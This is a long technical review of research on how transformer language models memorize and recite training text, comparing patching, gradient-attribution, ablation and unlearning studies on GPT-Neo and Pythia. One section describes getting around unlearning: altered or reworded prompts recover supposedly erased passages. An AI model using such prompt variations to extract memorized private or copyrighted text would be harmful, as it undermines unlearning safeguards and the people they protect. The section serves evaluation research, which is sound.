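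One part of Lasy's experiment closely resembles Stoehr's test of prompt words. In Branch Comparison, changing only the last word of the prompt usually stops the model from producing the next memorized token, and the patches reproduce this effect. Stoehr's group also found that replacing one well-chosen word, such as "email", could disrupt a recitation. Memorized text looked robust in their study only when they averaged the effects of random replacements over all 50 positions.

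The studies come closest to disagreeing in Stoehr's appendix, where patching single activations worked better for restoring the memorized token than for suppressing it. Branch Comparison found the opposite, but saturation of the loss could explain Stoehr's result. To find out whether the studies disagree, researchers would have to apply the same intervention to memorized and non-memorized passages on which the model is equally confident, then measure the same outcome.

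### What the trigger hypothesis predicts

Neither GPT-Neo study tested the trigger-and-storage hypothesis, and the two methods may not have found the parts it assigns to them. Head 2 in layer 1 stood out most in the weight gradients, and Stoehr's group suggested it might help the model look up a paragraph by its rare words. That would make the head part of a trigger, although Lasy's group counts the weights Stoehr's group found as storage. The circuits Lasy's group found may partly handle ordinary choices between tokens, such as "." and "who".

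If the trigger and the storage are separate, damaging a trigger should leave the stored passage intact, so another prompt might still make the model produce it. We should also be able to find some weights that hold content and others that only help the model process the prompt. Huang and colleagues provide evidence on both points, although they argue against the idea that particular weights are responsible for memorization.

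### New passages in Pythia's training

Huang continued training both Pythia models from the same checkpoint. The treatment model's training data included each new passage at regular intervals, typically once every 10,000 or 50,000 examples. The control model shows how the treatment model would have behaved without those passages.

The new material was 100 passages of 256 tokens, taken from news, encyclopedia articles, code, scientific papers and novels that appeared online after the Pile's cutoff date. The researchers checked that no passage shared more than 50 consecutive characters with the Pile. They also made a second version of each passage by shuffling its tokens. To measure memorization, they prompted the model with pieces of a passage, each 8 to 64 tokens long, and recorded the longest correct continuation.

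Models memorized longer stretches when the extra training started from a later checkpoint, which was already better at predicting text. They also generally memorized ordinary passages better than shuffled ones. Huang's group takes this second result as evidence against a simple lookup by unique identifier, since a shuffled passage has plenty of unusual word sequences that could identify it. The result counts somewhat against Stoehr's signature idea. However, a shuffled passage is also less predictable, so there is more to store, and the model could find the passage easily and still have trouble reciting it.

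The researchers also looked at passages that the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model could recite even though they were rare in its training data. Just over half were templates, such as repetitive code, whose variable parts usually appeared in the prompt. In several cases, a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the passage could already produce the text or something close to it. Some of what might be attributed to memory therefore came from general language ability.

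### Which tokens depend on the prompt?

Huang's group used patching to find out which recited tokens depended on the prompt. They had the 160-million-weight treatment model recite an inserted passage, stopping at each new token to replace the residual stream at one prompt token and one layer with its value from an unrelated text. If the next token changed, it depended on the replaced activation.

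Let $c_l$ be the share of replacements at location $l$ that change the token. Its dependence on the prompt is the largest value over all prompt tokens and layers:

$$d_t = \max_l c_l.$$

(The printed formula takes the maximum of the share that leave the token *unchanged* and subtracts it from 1. That would give the first recited token a score near 0, although the researchers state that it must be 1, so they presumably meant the minimum.)

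Many tokens did not depend on the prompt, and the share that depended on it fell as the recitation went on. Some depended on nearby grammar instead, such as a closing parenthesis on the opening one, or an object on the verb before it. In text without a clear structure, tokens depended on more of the prompt's rare words, which fits what Stoehr's group found for head 2. Many dependencies also reached the middle layers, where activations tend to represent more than the identity of a single word. A check on 50 passages with the 6.9-billion-weight model gave similar results.

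Huang's group concludes that no single representation of the prompt contains the whole passage, and that the model may memorize only some tokens and fill in the rest through ordinary prediction. This makes a one-time trigger followed by automatic playback unlikely. But a token that doesn't depend on the prompt can still depend on memory. Once the model has written "from the north pier at nine", those words may identify the ferry sentence just as well as the original prompt did. The test also replaced only one location at a time, so it could miss prompt words that each identify the sentence on their own, like the two paths in the max network.

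The control model, which had never seen the passages, gives a more direct estimate of how much ordinary prediction contributes. It correctly predicted about 25% of the tokens in the memorized sequences. The sample included shuffled passages, so the share is presumably higher for normal text. The extra training must still account for most of the tokens.

### Moving activations between models

The control and treatment models started from the same checkpoint and saw nearly the same data, so Huang's group could move activations from one to the other. They ran both models on a prompt for an inserted passage and replaced the control model's activations at one layer, for all the prompt tokens, with the treatment model's. At the last layer, this made the control model produce the next memorized token 85% of the time. But almost no replacement at any layer made it produce four memorized tokens in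 a row.

The researchers see this as further evidence that the memory is spread across tokens, but the trigger-and-storage hypothesis predicts the same result. The control model received the treatment model's activations for the prompt, then had to process each token it generated with its own weights, which had never been trained on the passage. If those weights lack the stored content, the recitation should fail after a word or two.

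The same technique can show whether a particular component's weights are responsible. For an MLP block, the researchers compared how often the control model produced the next memorized token under three conditions. In one, the treatment model's activations bypassed the block ($p_{\text{none}}$). In another, they also entered the block, which processed them with the control model's weights ($p_{\text{in}}$). In the last, the block's output came from the treatment model too ($p_{\text{out}}$). The ratio

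$$R = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

is the share of the block's contribution that weights without training on the passage can provide. With invented rates of 20%, 35% and 45%, it would be 15/25, or 0.6.

For most MLP blocks and attention layers, the ratio was above 0.5. It was only around 0.3 for the MLP blocks in layers 1 and 3 and the attention in layers 1 and 4, so Huang's group consider these likely places for memorized information. In their abstract, they challenge the view that memorization comes from specific weights, but these results are consistent with a weaker version of it. Most components contribute through general abilities, while a few in the lower layers seem to have changed more to accommodate the new text. Even in those few, the control model's weights accounted for about a third of the effect.

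In another experiment, they froze some of the weights during the extra training. When the passages appeared once every 10,000 examples, a model that could change only its MLP weights memorized 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as a model that could change all its weights. They conclude that MLP layers are strictly necessary for memorization and that the model can largely reuse attention it has already learned. "Strictly necessary" is a little strong, because the MLP blocks contain 35% of the model's weights and the attention heads only 17%. And when the passages appeared once every 50,000 examples, training either part alone failed. Freezing also shows where a model can store a passage when its other weights are fixed, which may differ from where it would store one if it could change them all.

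### Prompts that bring back unlearned text

Huang's group then returned to GPT-Neo 125M and tried to recover text after using three methods to make the model unlearn it. The methods were Stoehr's method of retraining the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, ordinary gradient ascent (which adjusts all the weights to raise the loss on the passage), and a method that switches off 0.1% of the model's neurons.

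Each passage had about 1,000 altered prompts. Some cut off the beginning of the original prompt or added up to 20 tokens of the memorized continuation. Others replaced a word with a similar one. The table gives the average number of correct tokens after unlearning, with the standard deviation. For each kind of altered prompt, it uses the best result.

| Unlearning method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Similar words |
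|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 ± 18 | 35 ± 15 | 31 ± 21 |
| Top 0.1% of weights | 23 ± 20 | 36 ± 16 | 34 ± 21 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 ± 4 | 14 ± 8 | 11 ± 10 |

The result for the original prompt is close to the 26.75 tokens that Stoehr's group reported, which is further evidence that retraining those weights does disrupt recitation. Unlearning worked quite well on most passages but failed completely on a sizeable minority, which the average doesn't show. After gradient ascent or retraining the selected weights, the model still recited 22% of the passages in full. If that share applies to each method, the other passages broke off after roughly 10 to 15 tokens on average.

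With the altered prompts, the share of fully recoverable passages rose to 56%. In one example, gradient ascent made the model garble a notice about unpublished court opinions in California. Changing the words "NOT TO BE" at the start of the prompt to "stay" brought back the original text. Pruning was harder to get around, but it often made the model produce repetitive text.

The best of 1,000 attempts will usually score higher than a single attempt, so the table doesn't show how well a typical altered prompt works. The best score is still the right measure of whether the text is gone, because someone trying to extract it could also make many attempts. Unlearning had often blocked one way of retrieving a passage without removing the passage itself, as one would expect if the stored text can survive damage to a trigger.

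However, this does not support the advice to target the trigger. Huang's group argue that blocking particular trigger strings would miss many others, and their experiments with the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book show how hard it is to predict which prompts will produce the memorized text. The 6.9-billion-weight model continued with that text after the researchers changed the Dursleys' name to Slytherin and their house number to twenty-one. But when they changed only the name, to Weasley, the model wrote that the couple were expecting a child. Lasy's proposal could avoid this difficulty if differently worded prompts for the same passage all depended on the same circuit. Lasy's group didn't test this, though they did test circuits across their two datasets and on other kinds of text.

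### Attention and MLPs on random sequences

It is hard to tell how much of a model's recitation of ordinary text comes from memory. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) avoided this problem in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* by training small transformers on random sequences of zeros and ones. These sequences have no grammar to guide prediction, so a model can predict the next bit only by recognizing the sequence and remembering how it continues.

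They generated 100,000 sequences of 100 bits and showed the model some far more often than others. A sequence counted as memorized when the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly, given the true bits before each one. This is less strict than the GPT-Neo tests, but requiring a perfect score would be unrealistic. It takes about 17 bits to tell 100,000 random sequences apart, so even a model with a perfect memory would have to guess some of the opening bits.

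Their most direct test of storage used models with one attention layer followed by an MLP. Halfway through training, they replaced all the sequences with new ones, and by the end the models had forgotten the original set. They then combined the final attention weights with the MLP weights saved before the switch. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the original sequences better than chance. So the old MLP weights must have held information about the original sequences, which attention weights trained on the new sequences could help retrieve.

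Nguyen's group don't report the opposite hybrid, with old attention weights and new MLP weights. If that hybrid also predicted the original sequences better than chance, that would suggest that attention stored some of them too. An above-chance result also doesn't show how much of the memorized text the hybrid lost. The experiment is good evidence that the MLP stores specific sequences, but it doesn't show that attention stores none.

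Other tests show what attention contributes. The researchers gave a model 1,000 sequences it had never seen and trained a simple classifier to identify each one from the model's activations. The classifier was soon more than 80% accurate when it used the attention outputs. Its accuracy with the MLP outputs stayed well below 50% and later declined, perhaps because the MLP has to turn the sequence's identity into a prediction. When the researchers froze the attention weights and trained only the MLP on new sequences, models whose attention outputs made sequences easier to identify learned the new ones better. Attention had thus learned a way of summarizing sequences that also worked for new ones.

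Models with their attention weights set to zero failed to learn the sequences. They were bound to fail, because without attention the MLP receives no information about earlier bits, so the failure isn't evidence of where memorized sequences are stored.

To show how such a division could work, Nguyen and colleagues built a simple mathematical memory. It summarizes the bits seen so far as a short list of numbers $\hat\varphi$, and each stored sequence $\mu$ has a matching list $\varphi_\mu$. The probability of retrieving that sequence is

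$$\pi_\mu = \frac{e^{\eta\,\hat\varphi\cdot\varphi_\mu}}{\sum_\nu e^{\eta\,\hat\varphi\cdot\varphi_\nu}},$$

where $\eta$ controls how strongly the memory favours the best match. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the sum of $\pi_\mu$ over all the stored sequences with a 1 in that position. Suppose there are three stored sequences, and the exponents are 2, 0 and 0. Their probabilities are then 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If only the first two continue with a 1, the model predicts a 1 with a probability of 0.89.

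This is close to Stoehr's suggestion of a signature that looks up a paragraph. Unlike a one-time trigger, the memory does a new lookup for every bit. The researchers built the division into this memory by hand, so its success shows that such a design could produce the behaviour they observed, but not that transformers use it.

The behaviour they wanted to explain was that models get faster at memorizing, which they call meta-memorization. After the switch to new sequences, the models learned them in much less time than the original ones. Rarer sequences, which the models usually mastered later in training, also needed fewer repetitions. If the number of repetitions for the sequence of rank $k$ falls as $k^{-\alpha}$, and its frequency falls as $k^{-1}$, then the amount memorized per training step grows as $t^{\beta}$, with

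$$\beta = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

The fitted values of $\alpha$ were about 0.7 for 12-layer models and 0.85 for one-layer models, which gives $\beta$ of about 2.3 and 5.7. These values of $\beta$ are rough because small changes in $\alpha$ have a large effect on $\beta$ when $\alpha$ is near 1. Larger models kept speeding up for longer, and the largest one-layer model learned some new sequences after seeing them once. Total capacity grew roughly in proportion to model size, at about 0.5 to 1 bit per weight.

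A reusable way of reading sequences would explain the acceleration, since the model wouldn't have to relearn it for each sequence. But it isn't much like the compact trigger that Lasy's group had in mind. The model would use it for every sequence, including new ones, and a language model might also use it for ordinary prediction. Disabling it could therefore stop recitation but also cause widespread damage.

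*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) provides independent support for storage in the MLP. Dong and colleagues trained small transformers to memorize 262,144 random pairs of keys and values. An ordinary model stored 2.98 bits per trainable weight, though its true capacity may be higher because it got every pair right. Freezing the MLPs at their random starting values reduced storage to 1.13 bits per trainable weight, while freezing the attention's query and key matrices reduced it only to 2.25. Since both changes reduced storage, Dong and colleagues conclude that MLPs and attention work together. Freezing the query and key matrices still left the attention's value and output matrices trainable, so the attention layers could still have stored some of the pairs.

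These experiments make a division between reading and storage more plausible, but they don't locate a passage very precisely, because the MLP blocks contain some 57 million weights, about two-thirds of the total in GPT-Neo's 600 matrices. Random bits also lack the predictable words that let a language model reconstruct part of a passage, a limitation that Nguyen's group acknowledge. A one-layer model can't show how reading and storage are divided among several attention layers and MLP blocks.

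### Larger models

Huang intervened mostly on a model with 160 million weights, and Nguyen tested storage in models with a single layer. Chen, Han and Miyao studied 20 models from six families, with up to 32 billion weights, in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026). They added random noise to the residual stream at the first layer and compared the activations in later layers with those from a run without noise.

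In all the families, later layers partly corrected the disturbance, but less well for memorized text. This need not contradict Stoehr's finding that memorized text withstands changes to the prompt, because Stoehr's group measured the words the model produced, while this comparison measured its internal activations. A model that gives one word a high probability can keep producing it even when its activations have shifted considerably. The noise also affected every position at once, whereas Stoehr's group replaced a single word.

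Chen and colleagues suggest that early layers prepare the information needed for recitation and later layers turn it into a confident prediction. This resembles a trigger followed by retrieval, but the evidence is indirect. In the later layers, the probability of the next token rose sharply for both memorized and non-memorized text, so Chen and colleagues treat that rise as part of how models generate any output.

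They also removed attention heads one at a time to see which mattered for recitation. In most models, a few heads were important for nearly every kind of memorized text. This doesn't establish a compact trigger, because they measured only memorized text, and the same heads could be just as important for everything else the model writes.

The distribution of important heads across layers was similar for models in the same family but differed between families. The researchers attribute this to how each family was trained. A pattern in GPT-Neo 125M may therefore not hold even for another model of the same size. These tests are also hard to repeat on the best-known open models, such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, because their developers have not released the training data.

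## Weight gradients followed through the training of Pythia

Pythia's developers published the training data in its original order, along with checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved during training. Eichin and colleagues used 33 of these checkpoints to study how memorized passages affect the weights over time. Stoehr's group had computed gradients only for a finished model. By the end of training, the loss on a memorized passage is almost flat, so the gradients give little information about how training changed the weights to fit it.

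### Splitting one training step

The method comes from Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ExPLAIND*, and applies the idea behind integrated gradients to weights. Integrated gradients follow a straight line between two inputs while the weights stay fixed. Here the text stays fixed, and the line runs from the weights before a training step, $\theta_s$, to the weights after it, $\theta_{s+1}$. The average gradient of the loss $\ell$ on a passage $x$ along this line is

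$$\Phi_s(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(\theta_s + t(\theta_{s+1}-\theta_s);\,x\big)\,dt.$$

Multiplying this average by the change in the weights gives the exact change in loss, for the same reason that integrated gradients sum to the total change in output.

The change in the weights has several sources. Pythia's optimizer, AdamW, averages the current gradient with those of earlier steps. The part carried over from earlier steps is called the first moment. AdamW then divides the result for each weight by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, which it estimates from an average of their squares, the second moment. It also shrinks every weight slightly towards zero, which is called weight decay. Training subtracts all of these parts from the weights, so

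$$\ell(\theta_{s+1};x)-\ell(\theta_s;x) = -\Phi_s(x)^\top\Big(\sum_z u_s^z + u_s^{\text{fm}} + u_s^{\text{reg}}\Big),$$

where $u_s^z$ comes from a passage $z$ in the current batch, $u_s^{\text{fm}}$ from the first moment and $u_s^{\text{reg}}$ from weight decay. The contribution of any one part $u$ is

$$-\Phi_s(x)^\top u = -\lVert\Phi_s(x)\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\,\cos(\Phi_s(x),u).$$

The three factors are the loss's sensitivity to changes in the weights, the size of the update, and the alignment between the update and the direction that lowers the loss fastest. An alignment of 1 means the update lowers the loss on $x$ as much as an update of its size can. At 0 the update has no effect on the loss, and a negative alignment means it raises the loss.

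For example, suppose a model has two weights and $\Phi = (3, 4)$, which gives a sensitivity of 5. The update might consist of these parts:

| Source | Amount subtracted from the weights | Size | Alignment | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The passage itself | (0.03, 0.04) | 0.05 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Other text | (−0.04, 0.03) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight decay | (−0.03, 0) | 0.03 | −0.6 | +0.09 |

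The loss falls by 0.16 in total. The other text has no overall effect because it raises the loss by 0.12 through one weight and lowers it by 0.12 through the other. To find effects like these, the researchers also computed the contributions of individual layers and weights.

A weight scores highly for a passage only if the loss is sensitive to the weight and training on the passage also changes it. Stoehr's group used scores that measured only this sensitivity.

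### Approximating a whole training run

The formula is exact for a single step if all of its terms are known. Pythia was trained for about 143,000 steps, and its developers didn't release the optimizer's internal state. Eichin's group therefore simulated one update at each of the 33 checkpoints, using 1,024 sequences from the end of the training data and inserting the passages they were studying. The scores estimate how training on a passage once more would change the model at that checkpoint, not how the model changed when it actually trained on the passage.

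The researchers estimated the second moment from 256 other sequences. By their calculation, this changes the size of the update by about 4%, or less than 10% if the gradients vary unusually widely. They also left out the first moment, which is a bigger departure from real training. AdamW's average gives the current batch a weight of only 10% and the average from earlier steps the other 90%. When *ExPLAIND* applied the method to EuroLLM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion weights, the first moment's effect kept switching between raising and lowering the loss. Its effects may therefore partly cancel over time, but that analysis wasn't about memorized passages.

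The researchers also had to approximate the integral, using 100 points along the line. In *ExPLAIND*, 100 points were enough to reproduce every classification made by three small networks, while 10 points reproduced only 75% of those made by a transformer. On EuroLLM, the scores matched the loss changes from simulated updates to within about 0.01%. This shows that the calculation works, but not that the simulated updates resemble the real ones.

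### Repeated and rare passages

The study covers six Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each model, the researchers chose 128 passages of 64 tokens and counted a passage as memorized if the model, given the first 32 tokens, reproduced the remaining 32 exactly. Biderman and colleagues had used the same test to compile the published lists of memorized passages. The GPT-Neo studies required the model to reproduce 50 tokens.

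The passages fell into four classes of 32. Two classes contained memorized passages, and the other two were controls. Within each pair, the continuations in one class occurred more than five times in the training data, and those in the other at most five times. The paper calls the repeated memorized passages "recited" and the rare ones "recollected".

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced these terms. It set the threshold at six copies because the model's confidence best distinguished memorized text from other text there. Confidence was of little use for text with many more copies. Prashanth's group also had a category for text that a model can work out from a simple pattern, such as a numbered list, and Eichin's group filtered out repetitive passages, code and text with many digits. Prashanth's group left out the 160-million-weight model because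 its list of memorized passages looked abnormal, possibly because of a bug. The newer study's results for that model therefore deserve less trust.

Some of the rare passages may be easy to predict rather than memorized. In Pythia-1B, the loss on rare memorized passages was already lower than the loss on the controls by step 1,000. If a passage occurs five times at random points in training, the chance that the model has seen it by then is about 3%. So memorization can't explain most of this early difference. The text must have been more predictable, or the model must have seen something very similar.

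Huang and colleagues had found that a model could produce some apparently memorized rare text before it had been trained on it. Prashanth and colleagues note that rare memorized prose often consists of legal or religious texts, and suggest that the model learns small differences between versions. But in their data, rare passages with many near-copies were no more likely to be memorized than others, so near-copies can't be the whole explanation.

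Eichin and colleagues conclude that much memorization happens early, as or even before the model learns basic grammar. By step 10,000, about 7% of the way through training, Pythia-1B ranked the correct token first at more than 80% of positions in the memorized passages, almost twice the rate for the controls. The conclusion is plausible for passages with hundreds or thousands of copies, since the model would have seen some copies very early. For rare passages, the same figures are better evidence that the text was predictable than that the model memorized it early.

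### Learning a passage and losing it again

The researchers compared the passages' self-alignment, which is how well a passage's own simulated update aligns with its average gradient. For most of training, it was 0.3 to 0.4 for repeated memorized passages, around 0.25 for rare ones and around 0.18 for the controls. They interpret the higher values as a stronger tendency for memorized passages to move the model towards reciting them.

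A high self-alignment doesn't necessarily mean that a passage is easy to memorize. A passage's update is its own gradient after AdamW has rescaled it weight by weight. Without the rescaling, a small step would give every passage a self-alignment close to 1, so differences in self-alignment depend largely on how unevenly AdamW rescales the gradient across the weights involved.

The other two factors help explain the pattern. Repeated memorized passages had the highest sensitivity but the smallest updates. Since AdamW divides each weight's update by the usual size of its gradients, this suggests that the passages depend on weights for which other text also produces large gradients.

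For repeated memorized passages, alignment with the rest of the batch turned negative around step 256 and kept falling until the end of training, which means that updates from other text worked against them. Their alignment with weight decay was also more negative than that of rare passages. For rare memorized passages and the controls, alignment with the rest of the batch stayed near zero for most of training. The researchers conclude that ordinary training keeps erasing repeated passages, so the model needs further copies to restore them, while rare passages remain memorized because other updates hardly affect them. The opposing effects were weaker in larger models.

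This is a reasonable explanation, but the negative alignment could be a consequence of memorization. Once a model predicts a passage much better than its general knowledge of language would allow, further training on other text can undo more. The repeated passages that the model did not memorize had no such negative alignment. There is also a selection effect, because the rare class includes only passages that the final model could still recite, which excludes any it had learned and then forgotten. A direct test would be to remove all further copies of the passages from training and measure how quickly the model forgot each kind.

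The scores contain some information about memorization that the loss doesn't. At step 10,000, a simple classifier based on Pythia-1B's loss correctly sorted 108 of the 128 passages into memorized and non-memorized. Adding the scores raised this to 116, while the scores alone gave 96. For the 6.9-billion-weight model, adding the scores to the loss raised the number correct from 99 to 113. These samples are small, and half of the passages were memorized, whereas memorized passages are a small minority of real training data.

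### Lower layers and MLP blocks

Eichin's group broke the scores down by layer and found that memorized passages were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers throughout training. Self-alignment was also highest there. Alignment between repeated passages and other text was most negative in the lowest four layers, so the same part of the model seemed to be involved in both learning and forgetting the repeated passages.

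This broadly agrees with the larger share of gradient that Stoehr and colleagues found in GPT-Neo's lower layers, but they measured the loss only on the text the model had to recite, while the loss here includes the prompt. That difference could be one reason why repeated memorized passages had the highest sensitivity in Pythia, whereas memorized passages in GPT-Neo had smaller gradients than other text.

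The method doesn't automatically favour lower layers. *ExPLAIND* also applied it to a tiny transformer that first memorized its modular addition training examples and later learned the general rule. During memorization, the most influential part was the decoder, at the output end of the model.

In Pythia-1B, the MLP blocks had the strongest self-alignment of any component type for repeated memorized passages. For rare memorized passages, self-alignment was about equal in the input embeddings and the MLP blocks. In both control groups, self-alignment in the MLP blocks was roughly half as strong. The attention heads' query, key and value matrices also had much higher self-alignment for memorized text than for the controls.

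The comparison between memorized text and the controls is more informative than the comparison between MLP blocks and attention. Each component's figure is its share of the whole model's alignment, summed over all its weights. The MLP blocks have about twice as many weights as the attention heads, which tends to increase their share. But their size is the same for every passage, so it can't explain why memorized text scores higher than the controls.

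### Setting the highest-scoring weights to zero

*ExPLAIND* describes its framework as "not designed to provide causal explanations", so high scores must be checked by experiment. Eichin and colleagues added up each weight's scores over the memorized passages and all checkpoints up to a chosen step. They set the highest-scoring weights in the finished model to zero and tested whether the model could still recite the passages. They also computed the loss on the controls to measure how much this damaged the model's predictions of other text.

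The first selection came mostly from the input embeddings, and setting those weights to zero damaged ordinary prediction as well as recitation. This may be because the score reflects how much training on a passage changed a weight, while zeroing removes the whole weight. If training moves an embedding weight from 0.50 to 0.51, the score reflects the change of 0.01, but zeroing also removes the 0.50 that was there before the model saw the passage. The researchers also tried replacing weights with the average of their group, with similar results, but this too discards the earlier value. Restoring the weight to 0.50 would test the score more fairly.

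The results were much better after the researchers excluded the embeddings and the weights that rescale activations. In Pythia-1B, setting the top 0.02% of the remaining weights to zero stopped almost all recitation, even with scores only up to step 2,000. With scores from later in training, the top 0.002% was enough. That is at most about 20,000 of the model's billion weights, and the smaller interventions raised the control loss by less than 0.1. A rise of 0.1 lowers the typical probability of a correct token by about 10%. In each model up to 2.8 billion weights, removing some number of weights stopped recitation without much harm to the controls.

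These percentages are far below the 0.1% that Stoehr's group retrained, but they don't show that Pythia stores memorized text more compactly, because setting a weight to zero can change it far more than ten small training steps. The weights were also tested on the same passages used to choose them, so it's unclear whether removing them would stop Pythia from reproducing other memorized passages, or whether each new set of passages would need its own selection of weights.

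Most of the selected weights were in attention layers, even though self-alignment had been strongest in the MLP blocks. These results are compatible because self-alignment depends on total scores, while the selection depends on the highest individual scores. If a thousand MLP weights each score 1 and ten attention weights each score 20, the MLP has the larger total (1,000 against 200), but the ten attention weights rank highest. An experiment that removes only the top few weights would remove little of the information spread thinly across the MLP blocks. Finding most of the selected weights in attention is therefore poor evidence that attention stores the text.

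The success of the intervention shows that the model needs the selected weights to recite the passages, but not that those weights contain the passages. A weight that helps an attention head read the prompt could receive a high score, because training on a passage may improve how the model recognizes it. Setting that weight to zero could then stop the recitation while leaving the stored continuation intact. Lasy's trigger-and-storage hypothesis assigned the weights found by gradients to storage, but gradients can just as well identify weights that trigger recitation.

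### One attention head in the first layer

The updates from repeated memorized passages tended to align with one another throughout training. Until about step 20,000, this alignment came mostly from attention in the lower layers. To see whether the passages shared a mechanism, Eichin's group chose the three attention layers where these updates aligned most strongly and set the weights of their heads to zero, one head at a time.

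Most heads in Pythia-1B had little effect on recitation. But without head 0 in layer 0, the model could recite only 5 of the 32 repeated passages and 1 of the 32 rare ones. Both counts probably started somewhat below 32, since even the intact models failed to recite some of the published passages. Removing the head also raised the control loss by about 0.25, which lowers the typical probability of a correct token by 22%. The paper describes this as leaving large parts of the model intact, but the smaller weight interventions caused less damage.

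A strict test of recitation can also make a moderate disturbance look dramatic. If removing the head gave each token a 7% chance of being wrong, the probability of getting 32 in a row right would be

$$0.93^{32} \approx 0.10,$$

so about 6 of 64 passages would survive. General damage might conceivably cause that many errors, although a model is usually confident about memorized text, and a small disturbance shouldn't often change a confident prediction. The control loss doesn't settle the question because it averages over easy and difficult tokens. A better control would be non-memorized text that the model predicts just as confidently.

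Even if the effect is specific to memorized text, the head is an unlikely place to store dozens of unrelated passages. It is in the first layer, so its inputs are the embeddings of individual tokens, which no other component has combined yet. The researchers link it to simple ways of processing context that models learn early in training, such as copying. The head can pass on information about which tokens came earlier, and later layers may need that information to recognize a passage. If they do, removing the head would interrupt many recitations at once, wherever their content was stored.

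Eichin's result is new evidence rather than a replication of the work on GPT-Neo, though the paper presents it as echoing that work. Stoehr and colleagues retrained the top 0.1% of weights from the whole model and never retrained a single head on its own. Eichin's result also doesn't confirm the role of GPT-Neo's head 2 in layer 1, because it concerns a different head in a different model.

The researchers found no comparable head in the models with 1.4 billion weights or more, where the strongest alignment between passages also moved to higher attention layers. Eichin and colleagues suggest that larger models have a more refined mechanism with several copies. The researchers removed only one head at a time, so they could have missed a pair of interchangeable heads, like the two paths in the max network. They also searched only three layers of each model, so they could have missed an important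 head elsewhere.

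## Removing attention layers and heads

Eichin and colleagues stopped most recitation in Pythia-1B by removing a single attention head. Other researchers have disabled whole attention layers, or more than half of a model's heads, and measured what the model could still recite. One such study concludes that attention in the upper layers is mainly responsible for memorization, while the gradient studies had pointed to the lower layers.

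### Bypassing a layer's attention

In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) tested GPT-Neo models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights and Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. They disabled attention in one layer at a time, leaving the MLP blocks and normalization (the steps that rescale activations) in place.

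To bypass attention, the researchers set $a_{ii}$ to 1 and all other attention weights to 0 in each head's mixture of value activations, $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$, leaving only the current position's own value, $v_i$. Suppose a head at the word "from" in the ferry sentence normally draws 70% of its mixture from "ferry", 20% from "island" and 10% from "from" itself. After the bypass, it draws 100% from "from". Setting the head's output to zero would be simpler, but it changes the range of activations that later layers receive, and the researchers report that the model then produces gibberish.

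The bypass tests whether the model needs the layer to move information between positions to recite a passage. It keeps the layer's value and output matrices, which still process the current token. If those matrices stored part of the passage, that part would remain in the model.

For each model family, the researchers collected 15,000 passages, and models of every size could recite more than 90% of them. The GPT-Neo models received 150-token prompts and had to produce the next 50 tokens exactly, while the Pythia models received 32-token prompts and had to produce the next 32. Five benchmarks measured general ability: ARC (school science questions), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and Wikitext (predicting the text of Wikipedia articles).

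Bypassing attention in an early layer ended recitation completely, but according to Menta's summary of the work, the model also stopped producing coherent text and failed the benchmarks. Bypassing it in a layer in the last quarter of the model, such as one of layers 18 to 24 in GPT-Neo 1.3B, greatly reduced recitation and barely affected the benchmark scores, a few of which rose. Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in deeper layers is "primarily responsible for memorization" and that earlier layers are crucial for reasoning and general ability.

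When the researchers bypassed a whole quarter of the layers at once, exact recitation fell to nearly zero whichever quarter they chose. Bypassing the last quarter lowered benchmark scores the least. So the case for locating memorized text in the upper layers depends on how well those benchmarks detect damage to the model's handling of other text.

The paper also offers a mathematical argument about how a change spreads upwards. If the bypass changes the last token's activations by $D$ at one layer, the change at the next layer satisfies

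$$\lVert D'\rVert \le (1+\lVert W\rVert)(1+\alpha)\lVert D\rVert,$$

where $W$ is a linear approximation of the next MLP block and $\alpha$ is the share of attention that the last token gives to itself. With $\lVert W\rVert = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, the change could grow by a factor of up to 2.6 in a single layer. An early bypass has more layers above it in which to grow, which may be why it is so destructive. But the formula gives only an upper limit, and it applies equally to memorized and non-memorized text. It therefore can't explain why a late bypass would affect memorized text in particular.

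### How the upper-layer and lower-layer results can both hold

Stoehr and colleagues found that memorized text had a larger share of its gradient in the lower layers of GPT-Neo 125M, and Eichin and colleagues found that memorized passages were most sensitive to changes in Pythia's lower layers. Differences between models probably don't fully explain why these results differ from Menta's, because Eichin's and Menta's studies both included the same three sizes of Pythia.

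The bypass experiment can't show whether the lower layers have a special role in memorization. A model has to combine the words of its prompt before it can recite a passage, answer a science question or produce any other text that fits the prompt. If it can't, all of these fail together. The collapse after an early bypass could therefore happen whether the lower layers store a great deal of memorized text or none.

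A late bypass has the opposite problem, because it can block text the model has already retrieved. Suppose that, in the ferry sentence, the lower layers raise the logit of "north" by 6, an attention layer near the top adds 1, and "south" has a total of 6.5. The intact model writes "north". Bypassing the upper layer's attention leaves "north" with only 6, so the model writes "south" and the recitation ends, even though the lower layers supplied six-sevenths of the logit for "north".

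As with Eichin's removal of a head, the strict recitation test can make a general disturbance look specific to memorization. The model chooses between a few answers on ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA, and predicts one word on LAMBADA, but a GPT-Neo recitation requires 50 correct tokens in a row. If a bypass gave each token a 2% chance of going wrong, nearly two-thirds of the recitations would fail, while a 2% chance of changing the final word would lower the LAMBADA score by at most 2 percentage points. Menta and colleagues also measured the share of correct tokens, but when the model continues from its own output, one early mistake can make all the later tokens wrong.

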